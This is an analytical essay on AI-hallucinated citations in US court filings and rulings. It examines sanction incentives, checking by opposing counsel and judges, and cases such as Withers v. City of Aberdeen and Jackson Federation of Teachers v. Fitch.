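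A rough calculation shows how often courts would have to fine lawyers to make checking citations worthwhile financially. If a lawyer's time is worth $200 an hour and reading the 20 opinions cited in a draft takes five hours, checking them costs $1,000. If each citation independently has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, about 64 percent of unchecked drafts contain at least one wrong citation. With a $2,500 fine, skipping the reading saves money on average unless courts fine more than about 62 percent of the lawyers who file a brief with a wrong citation.

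If 1 percent of citations are wrong, 18 percent of unchecked drafts with 20 citations contain an error. Even if courts caught every offender, the expected fine would be about $455, less than the cost of reading all 20 opinions. A fixed fine therefore gives lawyers less reason to check as the tools improve. Looking up 20 references, by contrast, might take ten minutes, or $33 worth of time. If 1 percent of the citations are invented, the lookups pay for themselves once courts fine about 7 percent of offenders. Fines should therefore encourage lawyers to confirm that cases exist much more than to read them, and would do little to reduce misrepresented holdings.

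Most lawyers have more to lose than the fine. The Sixth Circuit denied Howe pay for the whole appeal, removed him from the case and sent its opinion to disciplinary authorities, though it didn't fine him. The opinion also puts his name in legal databases. Lawyers who expect consequences like these have a much stronger reason to read the cases they cite, if they think they are likely enough to be caught.

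Leniency for signers who correct their errors reduces the expected penalty for making them. California's rule gives signers 21 days to withdraw or correct a paper even when the judge raises the problem, while the federal rule gives that period only when the opponent does. A lawyer who knows about this period might file an unchecked brief and wait to see whether anyone complains. But without it, a lawyer who finds a mistake has a reason to hide it. The period is probably worth keeping for honest mistakes, as long as the signer still has to pay for the time other people spent finding them.

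There is little evidence on whether penalties work. In June 2025, in *Powell v. Nelnet*, a Texas magistrate judge found that Hersh had acted recklessly, imposed no fine and warned that similar conduct would probably bring one. She swore in that case that her firm had taken steps to reinforce diligence and candor. About three months later, she filed the *Fletcher* brief. The warning did not stop her, but we can't tell from repeat offenders how many others became more careful.

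The overall numbers are also hard to interpret. Elrod counted 239 US cases involving lawyers in Charlotin's database in February 2026, and by October there were 587. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Comment to the California State Bar on AI-related proposed ethics rule changes*, writes of a "growing epidemic" of such filings by attorneys. The increase does not necessarily mean that sanctions fail to deter people, because the number of recorded cases is the product of five things: the number of filings, the share that involve AI, the share of those that nobody checks, the chance that an unchecked filing contains an error, and the chance that someone notices the error and a court writes about it.

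Sanctions mainly aim to reduce the share of AI-assisted work that nobody checks. If AI use quadrupled, detection doubled and the unchecked share fell by half, recorded cases would still quadruple, even though sanctions had worked well. Conversely, the fall in quarterly case counts during 2026 could be due to better models, with lawyers checking no more than before.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by auditing a random sample of filings from each past year. Using the same method for every year would remove the effect of changes in how often opponents and judges notice errors. Researchers would also need to know which filings involved AI. California's disclosure rule, expected to apply from January 1, 2027, could supply some of that information, although some lawyers will not comply.

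The new rules also make it possible to test whether such requirements reduce errors. California's duties cover lawyers but not self-represented litigants, so if lawyers' error rates fall faster after January, the rule may be part of the reason. However, the two groups use different tools and might have improved at different rates anyway. Florida offers a cleaner comparison because only some of its circuits already had local orders in June 2026. If a certification changes behavior, errors should fall most in the circuits that had no local order.

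### Litigants who sign for themselves

Self-represented litigants account for most of the US cases in Charlotin's database, and the argument for relying on the signer is much weaker for them. They don't get bar newsletters or ethics training, so many may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. They may have no access to a commercial database. Even if they read the full opinion, they may be unable to tell a holding from a passing remark or from the losing side's argument.

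Rule 11 makes some allowance for differences between signers, because what is reasonable depends on the circumstances. Florida's certification makes no such allowance, so a tenant without a lawyer and a partner at a large firm promise in the same words that the authorities are accurately cited. Connecticut's judges adopted a similar rule in June 2026. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that both lawyers and self-represented litigants must independently verify any citations, legal authorities and evidence that AI produces, and that violations can end the case.

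The argument for treating lawyers and self-represented litigants equally is that a false citation wastes the opponent's time and can mislead the judge no matter who signed it. In *Ferris v. Amazon.com Services* (2025), a federal court in Mississippi ordered a self-represented litigant to pay the costs Amazon had incurred in responding to invented citations. An opponent with less money than Amazon would need that reimbursement even more.

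The usual penalties work poorly on people without lawyers, who have no license to lose and many of whom cannot pay a fine. The remaining penalties affect the case itself. If a judge dismisses a valid claim because the plaintiff trusted a chatbot, the court reaches the wrong result, which is a more serious mistake than the citation error it was punishing. Texas's proposal deals with this better than Florida's because it would require judges to try lesser sanctions before dismissing a case, or explain why those would not be enough.

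California's exemption from the new rules avoids harsh results, but it leaves the largest group of recorded offenders subject only to the general requirement of a reasonable inquiry. A court could instead ask them for something they can do, such as listing where they found each case and whether they have read it. If a litigant answered "ChatGPT" and "no" for a case, the judge and the opponent would know to check that citation first. Courts could also tell litigants that they may explain what happened without citing any cases.

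Florida's order still lets courts educate people about AI and warn them about sanctions. A short warning on the filing page would cost almost nothing and would reach people before they file something they haven't checked. A court could show the warning to a random half of self-represented filers, then check a sample of filings from both groups for errors. This would provide better evidence of whether warnings make people check their filings than sanctions opinions do.

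## Detection by opposing counsel

If the person who signed a filing has not checked it, the next person with a reason to do so is the lawyer on the other side. The argument that adversarial procedure will correct AI errors depends on there being an opponent who wants to find errors, has the means and time to look for them, reports them to the court and convinces the judge.

In its strongest form, the argument is that opponents can catch important errors without looking up every citation. They have usually researched the same question for the other side, so they are well placed to notice when a brief omits a contrary decision, an error no citation check can find. They read most closely the cases that could make them lose, so the errors they miss should tend to be in places that matter little, such as a citation for a rule that nobody disputes. They also have more incentive to find mistakes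 than the lawyer who signs the brief, who mostly gains from finishing it.

### How an opponent checks a brief

A careful opponent looks up every citation, reads the decisions the argument depends on, runs those through a citator and searches for contrary authority. If they can't find a case, they can ask the lawyer who signed the filing for a copy. They can report what they find in their next brief, in a letter to the judge or in a motion for sanctions.

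In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd. v. Affable Avenue LLC* (February 2026), the New York federal judge Katherine Polk Failla describes how quickly another lawyer can detect false citations in a brief. On June 20, 2025, Steven Feldman filed a brief for one of the defendants in a trademark case. Two days later another lawyer, Joel MacMull, emailed him a list of at least 13 cited cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted. MacMull gave Feldman a day to withdraw the brief and explain why to the judge, then gave him another day. Feldman asked MacMull to check a new draft and falsely claimed to have told the court already. MacMull wrote to the judge on June 26. In August he wrote again to report another false citation, in a proposed reply brief. A letter can therefore deal with errors that appear after an opponent's last scheduled response.

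Failla entered a default judgment against Feldman's client and let MacMull apply for legal fees. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a case whose details match *Flycatcher*. It reports that in October 2026 a New York federal judge who had ended the case over false AI citations ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, after he gave them the "runaround" when they tried to collect.

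MacMull, however, represented another defendant who was also asking the judge to dismiss the case, so he was not strictly an opponent. He wrote to Feldman before the plaintiffs had responded to the brief. *Flycatcher* shows that a lawyer can find invented cases within days, but it is weaker evidence that self-interest will lead opposing counsel to look for them.

### Withers v. City of Aberdeen

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, lawyers on both sides cited cases that did not exist, and it was the judge who noticed. Tom Withers III, a Louisiana lawyer, was suing the Mississippi city over legal fees. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the briefs and a local lawyer whose signature also appeared on them. The *Sanctions Order* of June 8, 2026, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, lists six invented cases in three filings from late 2025.

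The City's brief asking for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, cited one invented case. Withers's opposition cited two more. The other three were in a brief disputing how much the City's lawyers owed Withers for an earlier failure to respond to the suit. Both sides had strong reasons to read these papers closely, because summary judgment could have ended the case and the City's lawyers had to pay the disputed fees themselves.

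The order mentions no warning from either side about the other's citations. Judge Sharion Aycock could not find the cases, and on December 10 she ordered all four lawyers to produce copies and explain themselves. The lawyers learned only then that their own filings cited invented cases.

Kathleen Wilson, who wrote Withers's opposition, had used an AI drafting program called First Drafts. She said she had not known what a hallucinated case was, but Aycock did not believe her. Kathryn Williams, who wrote the City's briefs, had used research software that, by her first account, was not built to cover Mississippi. Her firm's policy required lawyers to verify the software's output. Neither local lawyer had checked the citations. Mark McClinton, the City's local lawyer, had let Williams add his signature to filings he had not read.

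Withers's local lawyer, Shauncey Hunter Ridgeway, then audited his side's earlier filings. She found misrepresentations of law, a false quotation, and one of the same invented cases in another document, so the City's lawyers had already had several chances to notice a problem.

Williams pointed out that the legal propositions in her briefs were correct even though the cases were not real. Aycock found this irrelevant to the sanctions, but it may help explain why the errors were missed, since an opponent who agrees with a rule has little reason to look up the case cited for it.

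Aycock canceled the March trial and could not decide the summary judgment motion. She fined the four lawyers $8,000 in total, removed them all from the case, reported them to their state bars and barred Wilson and Williams from her court for two years. The clients had 60 days to find new lawyers. If Withers neither found one nor chose to represent himself, she would dismiss his case. Two months after apologizing to Aycock, Wilson had cited more invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy court.

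Aycock called the situation "unusual", and one case can't show how often both sides fail. The cause is probably more common, since a lawyer who doesn't look up the cases in their own brief is unlikely to look up the other side's. If half of lawyers checked citations, half never did, and opponents were paired at random, neither side would check in a quarter of cases. That share would rise to half if lawyers who check faced only each other. Actual pairings are likely somewhere between these two extremes, because a small dispute often means a small budget on both sides.

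### Who notices first

I have found no count of how often opponents notice AI errors before judges do.

 

Charlotin's database has columns for the party that used AI, the tool, the type of error and the penalty, but none for who detected the error. Stanford CIS, a research center at Stanford Law School, analyzed 114 US cases involving lawyers in which opposing counsel "and/or" the court had identified inaccuracies, but it did not separate counsel's detections from the court's. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports only that opponents often point out invented cases and judges sometimes discover them.

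Even an accurate count of who first noticed each error would not measure the share of errors that opponents catch, because it would leave out the errors nobody found. A court could estimate that share by having clerks check a sample of briefs before reading the other side's response. If the clerks found 40 false citations and opponents had reported 10 of them, opponents would be catching about a quarter of the errors that a clerk can find.

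### Filings that nobody opposes

Some filings have no opponent to check them. A defendant who never responds to a lawsuit will not check the plaintiff's request for a default judgment, and a judge may grant an emergency order before the other side has heard about it. Sometimes both sides want the same result. When both ask a judge to approve a settlement, neither gains by questioning a cited case that supports approval.

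Judges may know when a hearing is one-sided and read the papers more carefully, but this relies on the judge instead of the opponent to catch errors. These filings are also hard to study because most US cases are in state trial courts and, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) points out, those courts' opinions rarely reach Westlaw.

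An opponent without a lawyer can look up many citations for free and may use AI to check for mistakes. They are much less likely, though, to notice an overstated holding or a missing case.

Errors can also go unreported when a party has several opponents. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, a woman who had tripped on a loose brick sued the City and a landowner. According to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, her lawyer's appeal brief cited at least three apparently fictitious cases and misrepresented ten others. Neither defendant's lawyer told the court about these errors. The City's lawyer explained that she had concentrated on the part of the brief relevant to her client.

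### Whether checking pays

A sensible lawyer might decide not to check every case the other side cites. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026) gives several reasons. Even a bulk checking tool costs the client money, the lawyer has to confirm that each apparent error is more than a typo, and many citations support points that nobody disputes. Lawyers often agree on the standard of review, for instance, which sets out how closely appeal judges examine the decision below. In *Dec v. Mullin*, the two invented cases and the false quotation were in the section on that standard.

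An opponent can also defeat a bad argument without noticing its false citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), an employment dispute, a leasing agent's lawyer argued that the trial judge had no power to consider a second summary judgment motion. The California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the lawyer's opening brief were fabricated, including one attributed to *Schimmel v. Levin* that appeared to forbid such motions. But the state's supreme court had already held in *Le Francois v. Goel* that judges may reconsider their earlier rulings, so an opponent who found *Le Francois* could win this point without looking up *Schimmel*.

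The side that missed the errors won in *Noland*, *Landberg* and *Dec*. This only weakly supports the claim that opponents mostly overlook errors that do not matter, because the judges found the errors in all three cases. If the opponent and the judge both missed an invented case that changed the result, it would probably not appear in any list.

Courts have begun to award attorney fees to parties whose lawyers find AI errors in their opponents' filings. ABA Journal reports that in an Oregon case, defense lawyers flagged 15 references to nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations, and the judge ordered one of the plaintiffs' lawyers to pay $80,000 in attorney fees. In Puerto Rico, according to ABA Journal's *Some law firms reap fees for opponents' AI errors*, several firms sought nearly $88,000 after their opponents filed motions with at least 55 defective citations.

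| Case | Errors | Fees for the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 15 references to nonexistent cases, 8 false quotations | $80,000 |
| *Flycatcher* | At least 13 nonexistent cases, 8 false quotations | Nearly $39,000 |
| Puerto Rico | At least 55 defective citations | $24,492 |
| *Noland* | 21 false quotations in the opening brief, more in the reply | None |

The court in *Noland* considered the appeal frivolous but refused to award fees to the winning defendants because they had not alerted it to the false citations and apparently learned of them only from the court's own order, according to the opinion as quoted in ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*. The $10,000 fine against the lawyer who filed the false citations went to the court. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* (2025) concludes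 that checking an opponent's citations is now "a form of financial self-defense".

Fee awards give opposing counsel a limited incentive to check citations. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counts monetary sanctions in only 97 of the 524 US cases that Charlotin recorded for 2025. Fee awards also don't reimburse opponents for time spent checking briefs that turn out to be good. Suppose one brief in 20 cites an invented case. If looking up a brief's citations takes $33 of a lawyer's time, the opponent spends about $660 on lookups for each bad brief they find. If they read every cited opinion, at $1,000 per brief, they spend $20,000. Fee awards, like fines on those who sign briefs, therefore encourage lookups much more than reading.

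Judges are also pressing lawyers to check their opponents' filings. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota judge discovered invented cases only after the hearing, and the opposing lawyer admitted that he had not reviewed the cases cited against his client. The judge did not sanction him but wrote that lawyers must do "a basic cite-check" of the other side's cases. Nine days after her first order in *Withers*, Aycock told the parties in another case that she expected everyone to flag AI misuse.

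Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told ABA Journal that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be "somewhat of a slippery slope". He has a point, because their clients would pay for checking that the opposing signer should have done. Withholding fees, as in *Noland*, is a milder way to encourage checking, although the clients may bear that loss too.

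### Quick to write, slow to refute

A chatbot can write a brief in minutes, and someone who signs it without checking spends almost nothing on each false citation, while the opponent spends far more. The Puerto Rico firms' request came to as much as $1,600 per defective citation, and they recovered about $445.

Showing that a case does not exist takes longer than finding one that does. Judge Failla had to deal with four real cases to dispose of one false citation in Feldman's proposed reply brief. Feldman had cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C.* with two references, one leading to the middle of a criminal appeal and the other to a dispute about pet stores. He insisted that the case was real and sent Failla a screenshot of a search result with a similar name, but that was a credit reporting case with a different reference. He had meant to cite a fourth decision, from New York's highest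 court.

The imbalance may grow if cheaper drafting leads to more filings, as Liu and colleagues expect. They quote a Virginia federal court, which observed that AI helps self-represented litigants produce "voluminous pleadings" and makes false legal propositions more likely.

An opponent doesn't need to find every false citation to discredit a brief. In Feldman's first brief, 14 of the 60 cases did not exist, by his own count. Someone who looked up ten cases at random would have had about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that did not exist, and could then have checked the rest. An opponent with Westlaw can also run the whole brief through its checking tool.

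Spot checks work well only on briefs with many invented cases. If just one of a brief's 60 cases were invented, ten random lookups would have a 17 percent chance of finding it. As tools improve and errors become more isolated, spot checks will catch a smaller share of flawed briefs. Opponents can partly make up for this by checking the most important citations instead of a random ten.

### Telling the judge, and being believed

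Lawyers must report serious misconduct that they know about, according to UIC Law Library, but they have no general duty to investigate an opponent's filings, so a lawyer who never checks them has nothing to report. A lawyer who does find an error may still keep quiet because the error does no harm, because reporting it is not worth the trouble, or because their own brief might contain similar errors.

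A party whose lawyer fails to object to an opponent's fake citations may be unable to challenge them on appeal. *Torres Campos v. Munoz* was a California dispute between former partners over custody of their dog. Munoz's lawyer cited two fake cases, and Torres's lawyer missed them and included them in a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. In March 2026, the appeals court agreed that relying on the cases was an error, but ruled against Torres on that point because his lawyer had failed to object and had drafted the order herself. The ruling gives lawyers a strong reason to raise false citations early, but it doesn't help clients whose lawyers never notice them.

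Telling the signer first is fair, and may lead to a quick correction that no court records. It can also give a dishonest signer time to hide the problem. In the Oregon case, the judge found that a lawyer "attempted a cover-up" after the warning by removing the false material and refiling the argument, which still misstated the law. A court can limit what the signer gains by refiling. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes an October 2025 ruling that let a defendant refile a motion without its invented cases but not replace them with new authority or argument.

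Judges readily believe an opponent who reports an invented case, because they can look it up themselves. A misrepresented holding is harder to establish, since whoever signed the filing can call it a matter of interpretation. In *Landberg*, Justice Valerie Brathwaite Nelson said that the misrepresentations were too serious to be a "difference of opinion", but a slightly overstated holding leaves room for that defense. The judge must then read the opinion to choose between the two accounts, but the opponent's objection identifies which opinion to read.

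## Detection by judges, and AI errors in courts' own rulings

If no opponent objects, the judge has to choose which of the cited opinions to read. Unlike opponents, judges can order a lawyer to produce a case or explain a quotation, but they mostly do so after something in the filing has made them suspicious.

### From a routine check to a court order

A clerk with Westlaw and enough time can find every type of error in a citation, but will notice an omitted decision only by researching the question independently, as the judges in *D'Ambrosio* did.

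In December 2023, the judiciary of England and Wales issued guidance on AI that lists signs that can suggest to judges where to start checking. They include unfamiliar cases, American spelling, and parties citing different bodies of case law on the same issue. American spelling will become a weaker clue as models get better at matching a court's style, and none of these signs helps much in detecting an overstated holding in a familiar case.

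If a clerk can't find a case, the judge can order the party to produce a copy, as Castel did in *Mata* and Aycock did in *Withers*. The order takes little time to write and puts the work on the person who cited the case. It works best for invented cases, because someone has to read a real case to see that its holding was overstated. Even then, a lawyer may supply an invented opinion, as Mata's lawyers did with *Varghese*. They named a real judge, Patrick Higginbotham, as a member of the panel. He belongs to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit but sometimes sits on the Eleventh Circuit, the supposed source of the opinion, so the detail was plausible.

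A show-cause order requires the signer to explain why the judge should not impose a sanction. In a letter to Congress, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) cited Rule 11 and the contempt power as the basis for penalties in trial courts. *26-05*, from the newsletter 1910 and Beyond, reports that in *Fletcher* the Fifth Circuit, an appeals court, relied on an appellate rule about conduct unbecoming a member of the bar and on its inherent authority. A show-cause order can also bring out errors that nobody had noticed, as when Ridgeway audited her side's earlier filings in *Withers*. But it depends on honest answers, which Hersh did not give in *Fletcher*.

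A hearing is a good place to check whether a brief misrepresents a holding or draws a conclusion that doesn't follow. The judge can ask which page of a case supports a sentence in the brief, and a lawyer who has read the case should be able to answer. The judge or a clerk needs to have read the case too, or they may accept a confident wrong answer. Many motions never get a hearing, and the lawyer who appears may not have written the brief.

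Further briefing is the best tool for dealing with omitted authority. If a clerk finds an important case that neither side cited, the judge can name it and ask both sides to address it. This respects the principle that the parties frame the dispute, and it reduces the risk that the judge will misread the case without their help. A judge can also use further briefing to let an opponent answer an authority first cited in a reply brief, which the normal timetable does not allow. However, further briefing delays the case, and if a party has no opponent, only that party will respond.

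### What chambers have time to read

Three briefs on a motion might contain 60 citations. A clerk could look them all up in 30 minutes, at half a minute each, but reading the opinions at 15 minutes each would take 15 hours. With ten such motions a month, the reading would take 150 hours, which is nearly all of a clerk's working time. Looking up every citation but reading only the five authorities that matter most to the ruling would take under two hours per motion.

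That compromise should catch most invented cases and many of the overstated holdings that could change the result. It works less well when both sides accept a false statement of law, because the clerk mostly learns which authorities matter from the parties' arguments. Chambers should also do more of their own reading on unopposed motions, although a busy court will be tempted to do less.

In the last routine check, clerks verify the citations in the judge's own opinion. This can catch a party's error before the judge repeats it, which would make it more damaging. A one-word ruling has no citations, so it never gets this check. In the summer of 2025, two federal judges issued full opinions that, by their own accounts, had not been checked this way.

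### Two rulings withdrawn in July 2025

The judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, gave similar accounts of what had happened in their letters of October 2025 (Neals, 2025; Wingate, 2025). They wrote after questions from Senator Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee.

| | Neals | Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | Opinion in a securities suit, June 30 | Temporary restraining order, July 20 |
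| Who used AI | A law school intern | A law clerk |
| Tool | ChatGPT, for legal research | Perplexity, as a drafting assistant |
| What failed | An early draft went on the docket without the usual review | The same |
| Who noticed | The defendants' lawyers, July 22 | The defendants' lawyers, July 22 |
| What changed | A written ban on generative AI in research and drafting, and tighter review | A second clerk reviews every draft, and staff attach printed copies of all cited cases |

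The securities suit was against CorMedix, a drug company. In the letter asking Neals for an explanation, Grassley (2025) listed the problems the defendants' lawyers had reported in the opinion: statements attributed to the defendants that they denied making, quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions, and wrong outcomes for some cases. Neals withdrew the opinion and later issued a final version, explaining in a footnote that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion".

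Both judges wrote that drafts normally go through several levels of review, including cite-checking software whose results the clerks verify. If so, the AI produced the errors, but they reached the docket through a clerical mistake. More review would help only if courts also kept unreviewed drafts off the docket. Wingate's use of printed copies of the cited cases comes closest to ensuring this, because whoever files the order can see whether the copies are attached.

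Neals relies more on a ban than Wingate does. His chambers had already prohibited generative AI, though only by word of mouth, and the intern broke both that rule and the law school's. With a written policy, staff can't claim they didn't know the rule, but they still have to follow it. The policy also doesn't cover ordinary research tools with AI built in, and in *Farris* one such tool produced false quotations. Wingate's second review applies whatever the source of the error. A printout proves that a cited case exists, but the second clerk still has to read it to find a misquotation.

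In both cases, the parties could spot many of the errors because CorMedix knew what it had said and Mississippi's lawyers knew who had sued the state. A false statement about the law is easier to miss, and one remained in Wingate's corrected order.

### Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch

Wingate's order concerned House Bill 1193, a 2025 Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programs, training and course content in public schools and colleges. Teachers, students, parents and others sued in June 2025, arguing that the law violated their constitutional rights. On July 20 Wingate issued a temporary restraining order to block the law until he could consider the matter more fully.

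*5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports the errors the appeals court found in the judge's order. The order named as plaintiffs 11 people and organizations that had never been parties, and listed two officials as defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them. It claimed without evidence that three colleges or universities had already canceled programs because of the law. It also relied on declarations from four people who do not appear in the record and may not exist.

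The order attributed four phrases to the law that are not in it. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) lists them as "race or sex stereotyping," "race or sex scapegoating," "critical race theory" and "institutional bias." These were probably the order's most serious errors, worse than its wrong list of plaintiffs. The plaintiffs were challenging what the law prohibited, so invented statutory language could change the legal question.

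The state's lawyers reported errors in the order on July 22. The next day, Wingate's chambers replaced it with a corrected version that carried the original date, and removed the first version from public view. News From The States reported that the state asked him to restore the first version to the docket, arguing that the appeals court would need a complete record. He refused. According to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*, he relied on a rule that lets judges correct clerical mistakes and oversights.

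Wingate wrote in his letter that he removed the order so that no one, including people without lawyers, would cite it. He added that the docket recorded the replacement and that the clerk's office would keep a copy. His stated motive was reasonable, but leaving the order on the docket with a clear warning would have served the same purpose without hiding the evidence. The appeals judges could read the original only because the state had attached it to a later motion, and they called themselves "lucky" that it had.

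The corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 decision of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighboring states. Reporters at Mississippi Today searched for the case in July 2025 and could not find it. In his October letter, Wingate blamed the errors on a draft that had skipped review, but he did not mention *Cousins*. His account doesn't explain how an invented case remained in the corrected order, which either skipped review too or was reviewed without anyone catching the case.

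In August 2025 Wingate issued a preliminary injunction blocking parts of the law until a final ruling, and the state appealed. *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban* (Vance and Bose, 2026) reports that a year later the appeals court's clerk told the lawyers to be ready to argue whether another judge should take over. At the hearing on August 31, 2026, one judge asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. Rob McDuff, the plaintiffs' lawyer, agreed that the errors were serious but said it was "not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the restraining order.

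McDuff's argument has some merit, because a judge can decide a case and then have a clerk write up the reasons, so a false citation may not have affected the result. But outsiders can usually assess a decision only by its written reasons. If those include invented evidence and statutory language, the losing side has good grounds to doubt that the judge considered the real evidence and law.

The panel ruled on October 22, 2026. Judge Jerry Smith, joined by Judge Kurt Engelhardt, called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least" and wrote that Wingate had issued "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications." The panel vacated (canceled) the injunction and ordered the chief judge of the district to reassign the case to another judge. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, which contained these orders. The panel imposed no sanctions and did not decide whether the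 law was constitutional.

Reassignment is rare, and the case is limited evidence of how appeals courts will treat AI errors in other rulings. The worst fabrications were in the restraining order, not in the later injunction that the panel vacated. The panel also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, and Smith suggested that the district court, or its "AI agent," had manipulated the law to serve a policy agenda. An appeals court that agreed with the judge's legal analysis might have been more forgiving.

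The plaintiffs suffered much of the harm, although the errors came from the judge's chambers. They lost the injunction and must continue before a new judge, with ten pages of instructions from the panel on how to read the law. Their lawyer told the Associated Press that the blocked provisions would take effect seven days after the deadline to request a rehearing, or after the court refused one, according to ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026).

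### Orders that a party's lawyer drafts

An AI error can also enter a ruling without anyone in chambers using AI. Trial judges often ask a lawyer for one side, usually the winning side, to write a proposed order. The judge can edit the order but may simply sign it, which makes it the court's decision.

The Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam* seems to have gone wrong this way. Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in April 2022 and notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publishing a notice instead of having someone deliver the papers to her. The court granted the divorce that July. Shahid, who had moved to Texas, asked the court in October 2023 to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial judge refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases.

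In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the Court of Appeals of Georgia noted that the order "purports to have been prepared by" the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch (Watkins, 2025). Lynch had already cited the order's two false cases in her response to Shahid's request. None of the seven cases in that response appears to exist, so looking up any one of them would have revealed a problem before the judge ruled. The appeals court did not determine who put the false cases in the order, and it only suspected that Lynch's filings had involved AI.

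Shahid pointed out the two false cases when she asked for permission to appeal. Lynch did not respond to the point. Lynch's appeal brief cited 15 cases, of which seven were fictitious and four were real but irrelevant. She cited one of the fictitious cases to support a request that Shahid pay her fees. On June 30, 2025, the appeals court fined Lynch $2,500, the most its rules allow, vacated the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing.

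Shahid nearly lost because nobody had given the appeals court a transcript of the trial court hearing. Georgia's appeals courts normally presume that a trial judge followed the law, and without a transcript they cannot review the judge's findings on the evidence. Watkins held that the invented cases rebutted this presumption because the defect was visible in the order itself. If the proposed order had reached the same result without citing any cases, Shahid's appeal would have been much harder. The same may be true of an order that subtly overstates a real case.

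Signing a proposed order is risky because it bypasses several of the usual checks. No clerk has researched the draft, its author wants a particular result, and the judge has already decided who should win and may read it mainly to confirm that it reflects that decision. The other side may get to comment on the wording, but a person without a lawyer may not know what to look for. The safest practice is for chambers to check a proposed order as carefully as its own opinions. If there is no time, the judge can delete every authority that nobody in chambers has read.

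Courts can also extend certification requirements to these drafts, as a trial judge in Fulton County, Georgia, did eleven days after *Shahid*. *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Schwall, 2025) covers proposed orders as well as briefs, whether they come from lawyers or self-represented litigants. Another judge of the same court issued a similar order in July 2026 (Emadi, 2026). A judge who signs a draft without reading it would still miss a false certification.

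### What an appeal can correct

Appeal judges decide questions of law afresh, so they are well placed to correct a false statement of law, but they defer much more to the trial judge's findings of fact. An appeal can still leave a false statement uncorrected, because appeal judges mostly consider only the errors that the losing side raises and usually let a ruling stand if its mistakes did not affect the result.

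Most rulings never reach an appeals court. Federal appeals courts receive roughly 40,000 appeals a year, some of them from government agencies rather than trial courts, while federal trial courts receive around 400,000 new civil and criminal cases. Well under one trial court case in ten therefore leads to an appeal. Many rulings, such as a refusal to dismiss a lawsuit, normally can't be appealed until the case ends, and most civil cases settle first.

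Some appeals also require permission. The Georgia court granted Shahid permission to appeal in *Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam* (2024), almost a year before it ruled on the appeal. In *Tyrek Howard v. Jalonda Davis* (2025), it refused a similar request in a single sentence.

If one in ten false rulings were appealed and the appeal judges corrected all of them, nine in ten would still stand. The share corrected may be higher for rulings that cite invented cases, if the losing party discovers them, because it then has a strong argument for appeal. The winning party has no such incentive to report them, and Lynch defended an order in her client's favor without mentioning that it cited false cases.

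Even a successful appeal is slow. The Fifth Circuit ruled 15 months after Wingate's first order. Shahid won a new hearing 20 months after she asked to reopen the divorce. Appeals are a useful safeguard against errors that decide a case and that a well-represented loser notices, but they are a poor substitute for checking the ruling before the judge signs it.

Appeal courts can get a reference wrong even when they are examining false ones. The Lexis text of *Shahid* gives the number of the order granting permission as A25D0396, but the order itself is numbered A24D0396. The mistake would not mislead anyone for long.

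### How a false ruling can spread

A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, but lawyers cite such rulings as persuasive authority. If a judge adopts a false description of a precedent from a party's brief, another lawyer can later cite the ruling for the same point. That citation will pass every ordinary check, because the ruling exists, the quotation matches and the holding supports the sentence. A reader would have to check the precedent itself to find the mistake. A citator would help only if a later court had already criticized the ruling.

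AI tools could spread errors in courts' own rulings. If a retrieval system finds a ruling that contains a false statement, a model that summarizes the ruling accurately will repeat the error and can cite a real court decision for it.

There is little evidence of how often false rulings spread. Orders like the one in *Shahid* rarely reach the commercial databases, so most of the harm probably falls on the people in the case. A published federal opinion is more dangerous because other lawyers are more likely to find it. That risk is the main argument for correcting an opinion quickly, even when the result is right, and for clearly marking the old version as withdrawn so that anyone with a copy can find out.

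### Guidance for judges

The US federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to all its judges and staff on July 31, 2025, about a week after Neals and Wingate withdrew their rulings. A task force of judges, court executives, technology staff and chambers staff prepared it. The Administrative Office described the guidance to Congress as "general, non-technical suggestions" that allow judges and staff to experiment with AI.

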